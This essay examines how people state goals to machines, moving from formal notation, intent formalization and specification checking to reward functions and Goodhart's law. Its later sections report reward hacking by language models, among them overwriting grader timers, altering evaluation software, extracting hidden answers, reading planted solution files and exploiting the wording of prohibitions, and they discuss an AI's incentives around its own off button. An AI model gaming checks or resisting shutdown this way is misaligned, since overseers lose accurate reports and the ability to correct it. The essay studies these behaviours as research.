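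Dijkstra thought formal notation helped because a formal text has to satisfy only a few simple rules, which exclude a great deal of nonsense. Early machine code had almost no redundancy, so a mistake usually produced a wrong answer. Programming languages turned many such mistakes into error messages. Everyday language gives no such warning, and Dijkstra thought its "naturalness" came down to how easily we can use it to make statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious".

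He also appealed to the history of mathematics, arguing that Greek mathematics got stuck because it remained verbal and pictorial, and that progress resumed when people such as Vieta, Descartes and Leibniz designed symbols. This simplifies two thousand years of history, and Greek mathematics surely had other troubles. But his remark that symbols let schoolchildren do what once took a genius is hard to dispute.

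Rules of form catch only some kinds of nonsense, though. A program that deletes every guest on the list can be valid Python. Minsky had made a similar point eleven years earlier, in defense of programming. He thought people confused form with content. A Fortran programmer had to write GO TO rather than USE or PROCEED ON TO, but what followed GO TO could be almost anything. Following strict rules of form doesn't give programmers a precise idea of what their programs will do.

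Skeptics argued that every program does something definite, so no program can express a vague idea. Minsky replied that someone with a vague idea usually has a range of acceptable results in mind, and the program succeeds if its result falls within that range. He added that the programmer needn't write one fixed procedure, since a program can contain rules for choosing between procedures or weighing evidence.

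His example was a program by Bertram Raphael that had to decide whether "has" meant owning a thing or having it as a part. If the program's stored facts included such things only as parts, or only as property, it chose that meaning. After being told that a chain is part of a bicycle, it interpreted a power saw having a chain in the same sense. Once it had also been told that John owned a chain, it couldn't choose a meaning for a cuckoo clock having one and asked the user to rephrase.

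Minsky conceded that programming in this way takes tremendous skill, and compared the computer to a violin, which sounds terrible when a novice plays it. He also noted that after enough patches to a large program, its programmer begins "to hope instead of know" what it will do.

The two arguments are compatible, and pandas's function for removing duplicates illustrates both. If a programmer misspells a column name, the function stops with an error, as Dijkstra would want. If the programmer names no column, the function compares whole rows, even if the programmer has never considered which columns matter.

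Dijkstra suspected that machines programmed in people's native languages would be as hard to make as to use. They did take more than forty years to make, but people with no training now use them every day.

### Controlled languages

A controlled language uses ordinary words but has a restricted grammar and fixed rules of interpretation. Attempto Controlled English, which Norbert Fuchs and Rolf Schwitter described in 1996, reads like English, but software can translate each sentence into logic. Word order determines how "every" and "a" combine, for instance, so "Every Swede has a king" allows each Swede to have a different king. A writer who means one king for all of them has to introduce the king first.

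Such rules remove the ambiguity for the machine, but not necessarily for people, who may read the sentence as ordinary English and not notice that the software has chosen the other meaning. According to *FASTRIC* (Jin, 2025), early systems of this kind sacrificed naturalness and failed to scale.

Jin's own proposal gives plain-language prompts a formal structure by listing the stages of a conversation and what moves it from one to the next. The test used a script for a kindergarten mathematics tutor, written at four levels of detail. DeepSeek-V3.2 followed it perfectly at the three most detailed levels. ChatGPT-5 scored 0.90 out of 1 at the third level but only 0.39 at the fourth, where the instructions were most explicit. This was a single toy script, so the results may not carry over to other tasks. Still, the drop is a reminder that a language model, unlike a conventional program, can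 do worse with more exact instructions.

### Wolfram's computational language

Stephen Wolfram, the software designer who argued that someone has to define a machine's goals, has spent decades developing a language meant to be both exact and close to what people talk about. The Wolfram Language has thousands of built-in functions and includes facts about subjects such as cities, movies and chemical elements. In *How Should We Talk to AIs?* (2015), he argued that a few plain words are enough to give an AI simple goals, at least if it has shared enough of your life to know you well. He thought that more complex goals, or goals far from anything the AI has experienced, need a computational language. In his view, even a fairly simple algorithm would be as convoluted as a legal document if written in English. He admitted that having such a language might make him too quick to see a need for one.

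In *Computational Law, Symbolic Discourse and the AI Constitution* (2016), Wolfram proposed extending the Wolfram Language until people could write contracts in it. It could already represent the banana in "you should eat a banana", but not "you", "should" or "eat". To add "eat", its designers would choose one standard meaning, such as a person or animal taking in food, and ignore the rest. Wolfram accepted this loss of nuance because he only wanted a meaning that a machine could compute with. He thought anyone who wanted to be sure of accuracy should write in the exact language from the start.

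Choosing one meaning works well for "magnesium", which chemistry has already defined, but less well for the words that people go to court over. A fixed definition of "vehicle" would still not settle whether the memorial truck belongs in the park.

Language models have since made it easy to produce code from plain words. Wolfram (2024), in *Useful to the Point of Being Revolutionary*, introduced an assistant that writes Wolfram Language code from vague requests. Its usefulness surprised him, though he still thought words an inefficient way to build on the first results. In February 2026, in *Making Wolfram Tech Available as a Foundation Tool for LLM Systems*, he described language models as broad but not precise and offered them his language as a tool. By June, in *Launching Version 15 of Wolfram Language & Mathematica* (2026), he argued that plain words are a "quite imprecise" way to tell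 an AI what you want, except in rather simple cases. If the AI answers with code, however, the user can read the code to check whether the AI understood the request correctly.

Wolfram's view of plain words has hardly changed since 2015, but people can now use the exact language without writing it. Those who are fluent can still write it, often faster than they could describe what they want, while others only need to read it. For one reading of the guest-list request, the code could be `DeleteDuplicatesBy[guests, #email &]`. A host who has never programmed could probably tell that the rule concerns email addresses. The code doesn't show that the function keeps the first row in each group, so the host might not realize that John Smith will be removed from the list. Wolfram also sells the language, and his evidence is worked examples and his own experience rather than comparisons with other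 methods.

### The specificity crossover

Wagner and colleagues offer a proof of something close to Wolfram's claim. Their specificity crossover theorem uses four quantities to compare the length in bits of a request in plain words with that of an exact description of the result.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H(Y) | Entropy of the output | The average number of bits needed to pick out *Y*, the output the user has in mind, from all possible outputs |
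| R_formal | Redundancy | The extra bits that the formal language uses beyond H(Y) |
| Δ_trans | Translation gap | The extra bits that natural language uses because it has to serve every subject, not just this one |
| σ | Task specificity | The least information about *Y* that a result must carry to be acceptable almost every time |

If all outputs are equally likely, σ is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible outputs divided by the number of acceptable ones. If 4 of the host's 64 possible guest lists were acceptable, σ would be log₂ 16, or 4 bits. It is zero when every output is acceptable and equals H(Y) when only one is.

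The translation gap arises because an efficient language gives short descriptions to common things. If an output turns up a quarter of the time in some field, an efficient language for that field describes it in 2 bits. If natural language gives it a description suited to something that turns up one time in sixteen, the description takes 4 bits, 2 more than necessary. The gap is the average of this excess over all the outputs in the field, weighted by how often each occurs, and is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

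The theorem puts the threshold at

σ* = H(Y) + R_formal − Δ_trans

At or above σ*, natural language can't be shorter than the formal language. The proof has four steps:

1. The user turns the imagined output into a task and the task into words, and the listener turns the words into a result. Each stage depends only on the one before, so information about *Y* can't increase along the way. For the result to carry σ bits about *Y*, the words must carry at least σ bits.
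2. Natural language adds the translation gap, so the request takes at least σ + Δ_trans bits.
3. The formal description states everything about the output, whether or not the user cares about it, so it always takes H(Y) + R_formal bits.
4. The request can therefore be shorter only if σ + Δ_trans < H(Y) + R_formal, which is the same as σ < σ*.

Suppose H(Y) is 1,000 bits, the redundancy is 50 and the translation gap is 200. The threshold is 1,000 + 50 − 200 = 850 bits, and the formal description always takes 1,050 bits. A loose task with a specificity of 300 needs at least 500 bits of plain words, so the plain-word description can be shorter than the formal one. A strict task with a specificity of 950 needs at least 1,150 bits of plain words, so the formal description is shorter. The theorem doesn't guarantee that plain words are shorter below the threshold, because step 2 gives only a minimum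 for their length.

The threshold must also be below H(Y), since no task can be more specific than that, so the redundancy must be smaller than the translation gap. If the formal language had 250 bits of redundancy instead of 50, the threshold would be 1,050, and plain words might be shorter for every task.

Wagner and colleagues illustrate the strict end with a picture of 250 by 250 pixels. There are 2^1,500,000 such pictures, so specifying one exactly with an alphabet of 32 characters takes about 300,000 characters, roughly the length of a novel, and it would be easier to send the file.

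### Testing the theorem's assumptions

Step 2 of the proof is too strong. When any output will do, the user needn't say anything, yet the formula still requires 200 bits. The translation gap is the number of extra bits needed to describe an output completely in words, and a partial description should need only some of them. If the gap grew in proportion to the specificity, a description in plain words would take at least 1.2 bits for every bit of detail, and the threshold would move from 850 to 875. There would still be a crossover, because a complete description in words would take at least 1,200 bits against 1,050, but the exact threshold depends on how the gap grows.

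The theorem also considers only the length of a request. Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that the effort of learning a formal language may raise the threshold, but think this shouldn't eliminate the crossover. With these numbers it could, because any extra effort equivalent to more than 150 bits puts the threshold above 1,000, where no task can reach it. A programmer spreads the effort of learning Python over thousands of requests, while a host with one guest list would have to learn it for that list alone. If a plain request fails and the user has to repeat it with more detail, the plain-language version gets longer and the threshold falls.

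The argument also assumes that the user already has an output in mind. This leaves out undecided users and makes the formal language look longer than it needs to be, because the formal description is then in effect the finished output. A formal specification can also leave things open, like Minsky's range of acceptable results. If the language had a short expression for each set of acceptable outputs, a specification would need only about σ + 50 bits, against at least σ + 200 for plain words, and would be shorter at every level. Such expressions exist for "sorted" and "no repeats", but nobody has one for "professional styling", so plain words keep their advantage there.

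The proof also assumes a fixed translation gap, although people shorten their language by defining new terms. Suppose a host and a helper spend 300 bits agreeing on what "household" means, and this cuts the gap from 200 bits to 20 in every later request. By the second request, the definition has saved more bits than it used. The gap is then smaller than the formal language's redundancy, so the threshold rises to 1,030 and the crossover disappears. Wagner and colleagues themselves describe users of image generators who learn "magic words" such as "4k" and "artstation", which narrow the gap in a similar way. But a growing stock of terms with agreed definitions is partway to a formal language, and lawyers and mathematicians write this way.

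Finally, the proof assumes that the listener learns about the output only from the request. An assistant that has read the host's email may already know that the Smiths are father and son. Wolfram had this situation in mind for simple goals.

For these reasons, the theorem is a poor guide to whether a particular person should use plain words or an exact language, though it still counts against the idea that plain words will replace exact languages altogether. Wagner and colleagues recommend combining the two, using whichever suits each part of a task. For example, the host could ask in plain words for a friendly invitation and use an exact rule to decide who receives one.

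### Intent formalization

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) begins with almost the same request as the host's, to remove the duplicates from a list of integers. A typical language model writes a program that turns 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 into 1, 2, 3, 4. A user who wanted to drop every number that occurs twice would expect 1, 3, 4. Lahiri calls the difference between what a user means and what a program does the intent gap. It's an old problem in software, but AI makes it worse because models write code faster than people can review it, and the code usually looks right.

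His remedy, intent formalization, translates the user's informal request into specifications that a computer can check. The user or a model can write them at four levels.

| Level | What it might contain for the guest list | How the computer uses it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests | For these six rows, the result is rows 1, 2, 3 and 5 | Runs the program on the examples |
| Code contracts | Conditions that every result must meet | Checks them each time the program runs |
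| Logical contracts | The same conditions, written in logic for all possible lists | Proves, before the program runs, that it always meets them |
| Domain-specific language | A small notation for guest-list rules, such as "unique by email, keep first" | Generates the program from the rule |

Tests take the least effort, but a program can pass them and still fail on a list that wasn't tested. A contract covers every list the program receives, but it may reveal a problem only after the program has run. Proofs cover all lists, but they require more detailed specifications and special tools.

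The last level suits narrow fields where people have already agreed on what can vary. Lahiri describes 3DGen, a system in which language models turn the written standards for internet data formats into a specialized notation. Other software then produces provably correct code from that notation. 3DGen has done this for 20 formats.

A contract on a program's result is called a postcondition. For the reading that keeps one row per email address, the host's postcondition could be four lines of Python:

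```
emails = [row.email for row in result]
assert all(row in guests for row in result)
assert len(emails) == len(set(emails))
assert set(emails) == set(row.email for row in guests)
```

The first line collects the addresses in the result. The three assertions then require that every row comes from the original list, that no address appears twice and that no address is missing. Keeping rows 1, 2, 3 and 5 passes, and so does replacing row 3 with row 4, row 5 with row 6, or both, so four of the 64 possible results are acceptable. The postcondition therefore doesn't specify whether Jon or John stays on the list, which the host may not care about or may not have noticed.

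### Sound and complete specifications

Lahiri judges a specification by whether it is sound, meaning it never rejects a correct result, and complete, meaning it rejects every incorrect one. If the host added a condition that no name may appear twice, the specification would be unsound for this reading, because it would reject the correct result, which has two rows for Maria Lopez. If the host instead removed the last assertion, the specification would be incomplete, because an empty guest list would pass.

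Experts can miss this kind of mistake. In one of Lahiri's examples, GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the common elements of two lists. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers labeled it "strong". But an empty result meets both requirements because it has no elements, so a program that always returned an empty result would satisfy the specification. The correction is to require that an element be in the result if and only if it is in both lists.

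Software can estimate both properties from examples. Given the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the correct result is 2, 3, and a sound specification must accept it. To estimate completeness, the software changes this result and counts how many of the wrong versions the specification rejects. The "strong" specification rejects 2, 3, 4 and 2, 2, 3 but accepts the empty list and the list containing only 2, so it scores 50 per cent on these four. The corrected version rejects all four. In the full evaluation, such checks found five faulty specifications that human labelers had missed, three with the wrong label and two with copying errors.

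These scores are only as reliable as the test examples. A specification can pass every test and still reject a correct result that nobody thought to include. Someone also has to supply the right answers, which requires knowing what the user wanted.

Papers also define the two terms differently. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), a specification is sound if everything it allows is intended, and complete if it allows everything intended. These definitions reverse Lahiri's, and under them the GPT-4 specification would be complete but unsound.

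### TiCoder

If only the user knows the right answers, a system should ask for them in a way that takes the user as little effort as possible. TiCoder, which Lahiri helped to develop, does this with tests. A language model writes several candidate programs for a request, along with examples of inputs and outputs that fit some candidates but not others. The user marks each example as right, wrong or undefined, and the system discards the candidates that don't match the user's answers.

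If a user requests a program that finds the shared elements of two lists, TiCoder might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. A user who answers no rules out every program that keeps repeats, without reading any code.

The same approach could work for the guest list. Three questions are enough to identify which of the eight readings the host means: whether both Marias should stay, whether both Smiths should stay, and whether Ana Ruiz should still have a row. Each question divides the readings in half, so if the readings are equally likely, each answer provides one bit. A host who answers yes, no and yes wants one row per email address. A host who finds it hard to choose between rules for matching columns could probably still answer questions about guests they know.

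*LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) describes a study of whether TiCoder helps people judge AI-written code. According to Lahiri, the fifteen professional developers who took part judged the code correctly 40 per cent of the time without TiCoder and 84 per cent with it, and reported a lower mental load when using it.

This early result comes from a small study that used short benchmark problems and models that are now old. The problems had known answers, so the study doesn't show how well people do when they have to work out what they themselves want. Even with TiCoder, the developers were wrong about one time in six. But the effect was large, probably because an example is easier to judge than a program, and that is still true with newer models.

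### Translating plain requests into formal ones

Autoformalization is the automatic translation of plain language into a formal language. Lahiri uses the word only for the faithful translation of a complete text, whereas intent formalization starts from an incomplete request and may specify only the parts most open to misreading. In practice the two overlap, and recent work deals with both.

*Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes Astrogator, a system for checking code written in Ansible, a language for setting up computers. Users can't easily check Ansible code themselves because details such as the correct name for a piece of software can differ between versions of Linux. Astrogator uses a formal query language that resembles English. The user confirms that the query expresses what they want, and a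 separate program checks the generated code against it. On 21 tasks, the checker verified correct code in 83 per cent of cases and caught incorrect code in 92 per cent. The query language is similar to Attempto English but limited to one field, and language models write the code.

Another way to check a translation is to translate it back. Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, tested this with a tool called Monty. A language model writes several formal versions of a plain-English requirement, such as that an item inserted at a valid position in a list must be found there afterwards. A model then describes each version in plain English and compares the description with the original, clause by clause. The comparison exposed a version that wrongly excluded insertion at the end of a list. Monty also runs the code to see which versions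 hold, and when two plausible versions remain, it produces an example on which they differ and asks the user to choose.

On 541 tasks from 22 Java classes, Monty made translations more reliable. With a fairly small model, the share of correct answers rose from 75 to 91.6 per cent on one dataset and from 64 to 85 per cent on another. But the "user" in these experiments was a program with access to the correct answer. Real programmers would sometimes choose wrongly, so the gains in practice may be smaller.

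*claimcheck* (Amster, 2026) also uses back-translation, but the model that translates the formal text into English never sees the original requirement, so it can't copy it. A second model judges whether the translation and the requirement express the same guarantee. The accompanying benchmark has 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal texts in four formal languages.

Back-translation compares a formula with a sentence, which is of limited use when the sentence has several meanings. "Remove the duplicates" could mean "keep one row per email address" or "keep one row per name", and a judge with only the request has no good reason to accept one and reject the other. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) proposes translating each requirement several times and using a logic solver to test whether the versions are equivalent. If the versions keep differing in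 meaning, the requirement probably has more than one plausible reading, and the system asks for clarification. The method also flagged 2 of the 64 requirements in a published dialysis machine specification as redundant.

Disagreement among a model's translations is a useful warning, but agreement is much weaker evidence that they match what the person wants. If a model has learned that people who mention duplicates nearly always want to keep one copy, all its translations will keep one. The election official who wants to discard every ballot from anyone who voted twice would get no warning that the translations are wrong.

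### Why only the user can confirm a specification

A computer can compare a program with a specification because both are formal, but it can't compare a specification with an intention. Councilman and colleagues describe the user's intent as the set of programs the user would accept, and point out that nobody else can test whether a program belongs to it. Writing the intention down in more detail produces another specification, which also needs checking.

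Mathematics is easier in this respect. Other people could confirm that Alpöge's theorem was the Riemann hypothesis because mathematicians had agreed on what the hypothesis states. The host's wishes have no such public statement. A friend who knows the family might guess well about the Smiths, but the host would still have to confirm the guess.

The user's approval isn't a guarantee either, because people can approve only what they understand and tend to consider the cases in front of them. Suppose the host knows that Jon and John Smith are the same man, reads the three conditions on email addresses and approves them. Then the seventh reply arrives, from Maria Lopez, who gives her address as jon@c.example. The conditions now allow a program to keep her row and delete both Smith rows, so Jon loses his invitation under a rule the host approved.

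## Goals stated as a score to maximise

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960) warned people who give a machine a goal and leave it to find the method. If the machine works too fast for anyone to interfere, he argued, people need to be certain beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they actually want. In one of his examples, an owner who programs a bottle factory for maximum production may go bankrupt, with a huge stock of bottles that nobody will buy, before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener also considered a machine that learns to wage war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of the country's survival.

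Wiener was thinking of programs that learn, such as IBM's checkers player. A program of this kind gives numerical weights to things like the number of pieces and their mobility, and adjusts the weights to fit its record of wins and losses. After 10 to 20 hours, IBM's program could beat the person who had programmed it. Its makers could give it the goal they really had because the rules of checkers define a win exactly, whereas no rules define exactly what a factory owner wants.

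The modern form of Wiener's "purpose" is a reward function, a rule that gives outcomes a numerical score. Designers build or train a system to maximize that score. Unlike a specification, which accepts some results and rejects the rest, a reward function ranks them all. That seems to suit the host, who wants to remove the duplicates without losing any guests and may have to trade one goal against the other.

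### Scoring the guest list

Suppose the host scores a list as its number of rows minus 2 for each pair of rows that share a name or an email address. The original list has six rows and three matching pairs (the Marias, the Smiths and the Anas), so it scores 0. Deleting one row of a pair loses 1 point but removes a 2-point penalty. The highest-scoring lists that a machine can reach by deletion therefore have three rows, one from each pair, and score 3.

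There are eight such lists, all with the same score. If the two Marias are different women, each list leaves out a real guest. The host would then prefer a list with both Marias, one Smith and one Ana, but that list scores only 2.

Suppose the machine may also edit the fields. It can change one Maria Lopez to Maria Lopes, change John Smith's address to jom@c.example, and alter one letter each in the second Ana's name and address. With these four letters changed, no two rows match, and the list scores 6. All the duplicates are still there but are harder to find, and two addresses are now wrong.

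| Result | Rows | Matching pairs | Score at 2 per pair | Score at 0.5 per pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original list | 6 | 3 | 0 | 4.5 |
| One row deleted from each pair | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Fields edited until no rows match | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The last column shows how much depends on the weight. At a weight of 0.5, deleting a row loses more points than it saves, so a machine that can only delete leaves the list unchanged. The behavior switches at a weight of 1. A weight of 2 means the host would give up as many as two guests to remove one matching pair, which few hosts would agree to if someone put it that way.

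The host could add a penalty for each edited field. A penalty above 1 point would stop the machine from editing fields to avoid a match, but it would also lower the score for correcting a misspelled address. If the machine could add rows, it would then invent guests, and the score would have no maximum. The postcondition that required every row to come from the original list would rule out both tricks, but its author also had to foresee them or exclude them by luck.

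### Proxies and Goodhart's law

The host's score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what a person wants. Specification gaming is behavior that satisfies the stated objective without achieving its purpose. Researchers often call it reward hacking when the objective is a reward.

This general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975, while discussing monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In lists that people have typed in the ordinary way, fewer matching rows usually mean fewer duplicates, but a machine's search for the highest score can favour lists where this isn't true.

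The best-known case comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and training makes the ones that raised its reward more likely. In 2016 OpenAI researchers trained a system to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. They rewarded it only for points, which the game awards for hitting targets along the course, and assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. The system instead found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets as they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and didn't finish, yet it scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) mentions this boat alongside a textbook's example of a vacuum cleaner that throws out its dust in order to collect more.

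Proxies also cause trouble outside games. A 2020 Quanta Magazine article describes how YouTube's recommendation software, which aimed to maximize viewing time, seemed to lead viewers toward increasingly extreme videos. Some of the evidence was anecdotal. One researcher, for example, watched campaign rallies and then got recommendations for Holocaust denial. In the same article, the AI scientist Dorsa Sadigh recalls getting stuck behind a self-driving car that had stopped to avoid something like a plastic bag. The computer scientist Stuart Russell concludes that nobody can list every goal, exception and caveat in a reward function and give each the right weight.

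### The broom and the cauldron

Even a modest goal can go wrong when a machine maximizes a score. Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, argued this in a talk at Google, published by MIRI as *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*. He used a thought experiment based on the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. Wiener had used the same fable earlier.

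Suppose Mickey writes the broom a program that scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty, and that looks for the action with the highest expected score. Mickey himself cares about more than the cauldron. In Soares's version, he would score a flooded workshop −10, a death −1,000,000 and a funny result +0.2, among many other things.

The instruction to maximize creates a further difficulty, besides the missing terms. The score can never exceed 1, but that doesn't limit how much the program will do to raise its expected score. Suppose the broom's program puts the probability that the cauldron is full at 99.9 per cent, and another bucket, in case there is a leak, would raise it to 99.91 per cent. The bucket adds 0.0001 to the program's expected score and subtracts nothing. If it also brings a 10 per cent chance of flooding the workshop, Mickey loses 1 point on average, ten thousand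 times what the program gains. The program still fetches the bucket, then looks for another way to raise the probability slightly.

Mickey could add an off button and give the broom 1 point for being suspended whenever the button is on. The program would then have a reason to make people press the button, or to stop them, depending on which point was easier to get. Soares also considers a bonus that makes the expected score the same whether or not the button is pressed. The program then has no reason to interfere, but it behaves as if nobody will ever press the button, and would accept an update that deleted it. Soares knew of no scoring rule that avoided both problems.

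The argument is sound for a program that searches for the action with the highest expected score and predicts consequences well. A trained language model isn't obviously such a program. Training uses scores to adjust the model's parameters, but the model needn't calculate any score when it acts. The cauldron example therefore shows what follows if a system really maximizes a score, and we have to measure how far trained models behave that way.

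### Reward hacking in language models

AI companies now train language models partly on rewards that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reports that OpenAI's o3 hacked the score in 39 of 128 runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one task, which rewarded a fast program, it did so in all 21 runs, for example by computing the answer in advance so that the program only appeared to be fast. In other tasks, it overwrote the grader's timer or altered the evaluation software so that it always gave a perfect score.

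Reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench as on another of METR's task sets. METR suggests this may be because o3 could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, but the tasks may also have been harder, and the software around the model was different.

In June 2026, cheating made one of METR's measurements almost impossible to interpret. METR was trying to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. It detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software (METR, 2026). In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

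| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

The estimates differ by a factor of more than 20, and which one to use depends on what the task was meant to test. METR doesn't consider any of them robust. It also thinks that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often models cheat. OpenAI had the right to approve the post, though METR writes that the review didn't change its conclusions.

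*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a proxy can diverge from the goal in ordinary programming. Coding agents were given 30 projects, from a small parser to an operating-system kernel, each with a written specification and tests they could run. A second, hidden set of tests combined features that the visible tests checked one at a time. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test did both in one query. The specification already required such combinations, so a correct program should pass both sets.

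The agents passed nearly all the visible tests. The gap between their scores on the visible and hidden tests grew with the size of the project, and its 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the code. In one extreme case, an agent wrote a 2,900-line compiler that was just a table of memorized test inputs. Giving the agents more attempts didn't close the gap and sometimes widened it.

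Zhao and colleagues attribute the whole gap to reward hacking, which seems too strong. Weaker models had larger gaps, and a database that fails when its features are used together may just be badly built. Project size explained only about a fifth of the variation. But a developer who sees only the visible tests can't distinguish a badly built program from one written to game the tests, and would accept both.

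### Telling models not to cheat

Unlike the boat, a language model can be given its purpose in words as well as a score. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) tested how much this helps. The researchers took 89 programming tasks and planted a folder containing the official solution and tests where the agent could find it, and software logged every access to those files. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent opened them.

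| Model | No warning | Told to avoid unintended solutions | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 1.1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 7.0 | 16.3 |

The general warning roughly halved the rate for four of the models, and naming the forbidden files reduced it to nearly zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse with the general warning than without it. Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the most realistic condition, because a designer who knew the exact loophole could close it. A host who hasn't thought of editing doesn't know the loophole either.

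I would be careful with the first column. Roth and colleagues describe a note in the folder as a sign that agents shouldn't explore it, but the note only explains what the files are for. In one of these runs, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read the tests and offered to redo the work without them. A new employee who found the folder might have done the same, so some of these cases look more like an underspecified request than a hack. But the software detected only the planted hack, so the agents may have used others.

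Exact prohibitions can also have loopholes. When GLM-5.2 was told not to read a folder's contents, it ran the files in the folder. Its written reasoning included the point that the instruction forbade reading the files but not running them.

Other benchmarks give very different hacking rates. On ImpossibleBench, where a program can pass the tests only by violating the specification, the same models except Gemini hacked 78 to 100 per cent of the tasks. On EvilGenie, they hacked at most 2 per cent. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports rates from 0 per cent, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, to 13.9 per cent, for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

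The newest comparisons show large differences between companies' models. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, gives Claude Opus 5.5 a cheating rate of 11 per cent and xAI's Grok 78 per cent. The security company Gray Swan launched its own tracker in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, across 25 scenarios, this tracker puts Opus 5.5 at 4.1 per cent, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 0.8 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8 per cent.

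Low cheating rates may partly reflect models recognizing that they are being tested. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra had. I don't think anyone can yet give a single figure for how often a model cheats, because it depends so much on the task, the wording and the incentive to cheat. These rates also don't establish whether a model that understands a goal will pursue it.

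### Inverse reward design

The host who left out a penalty for editing had in mind a machine that could only delete, and for that machine the omission wasn't a mistake. Building on this idea, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that a machine should treat a written score as evidence about the true goal in the situations its designer was considering, not as the definition of the goal. The machine then has to infer the goal from the score, which they call inverse reward design.

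The method resembles the Rational Speech Acts model. The designer corresponds to the speaker, the written score to the word, and the machine to the listener, who asks why the speaker chose that word. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite Grice and call their method pragmatic reward interpretation.

They describe each outcome by a list of features, φ, and calculate the score by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding the results. For the guest list, the features could be the number of rows, the number of matching pairs and the number of edited fields. The host's written weights are then 1, −2 and 0. The method has two formulas:

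P(*w̃* | *w*\*, *M̃*) ∝ exp(β · *w*\* · φ̃)

P(*w*\* | *w̃*, *M̃*) ∝ P(*w̃* | *w*\*, *M̃*) · P(*w*\*)

*w̃* is the set of written weights, *w*\* is the set of true weights, and *M̃* is the situation the designer had in mind. φ̃ is the average feature list of the results the designer expects if a machine follows *w̃* in that situation, so *w*\* · φ̃ is how good those results really are. β measures how well the designer chooses scores, and P(*w*\*) is the probability of each possible goal before the machine sees the score. In the first formula, we divide by the total over all the scores the designer might have written.

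Suppose β is 1 and the host could have set the penalty for a matching pair to either 2 or 0.5. The host expects the machine to find the best list by deleting rows. A penalty of 2 would produce the three-row list, and a penalty of 0.5 would leave the list unchanged.

| True cost of a pair | True value of the three-row list | True value of the untouched list | Chance that the host writes 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
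| 2 | 3 | 0 | e³/(e³ + e⁰) = 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 4.5 | e³/(e³ + e⁴·⁵) = 0.18 |

If both goals were equally likely beforehand, the probability that a pair really costs the host 2 is 0.95/(0.95 + 0.18), or about 84 per cent. The written number is good but not conclusive evidence.

Suppose the host may also dislike edited fields, at 5 points each. Neither list in the table contains an edited field, so the values and the chance that the host writes 2 stay the same. If the machine had assigned a 50 per cent chance to the host minding edits, it should keep that estimate. The missing penalty is no evidence that the host is happy with edits, because the host had no reason to include that penalty.

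When the machine can edit, it has to act on this uncertainty. The edited list, with its four changed fields, is worth 6 if the host doesn't mind and −14 if the host does. Choosing the plan with the highest average value wouldn't always prevent the edits. If the machine assigns only a 10 per cent chance to the host minding, the edited list is worth 4 on average, more than the 3 for the three-row list. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the machine choose the plan with the best worst case, which here is the three-row list.

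"Inverse Reward Design" tests its method in simulation with a robot that crosses a map to reach a target. The robot's designer prefers dirt paths to grass and hasn't considered lava, which appears only after the robot is in use. A robot that took the score literally could drive through the lava, while one that used inverse reward design reliably avoided it in the simplest version, where the robot had a feature for each type of terrain. The method also did well when the robot had only raw measurements with no label for lava. Both robots did much worse when the score depended on a classifier that had never seen lava and might mistake it for the target.

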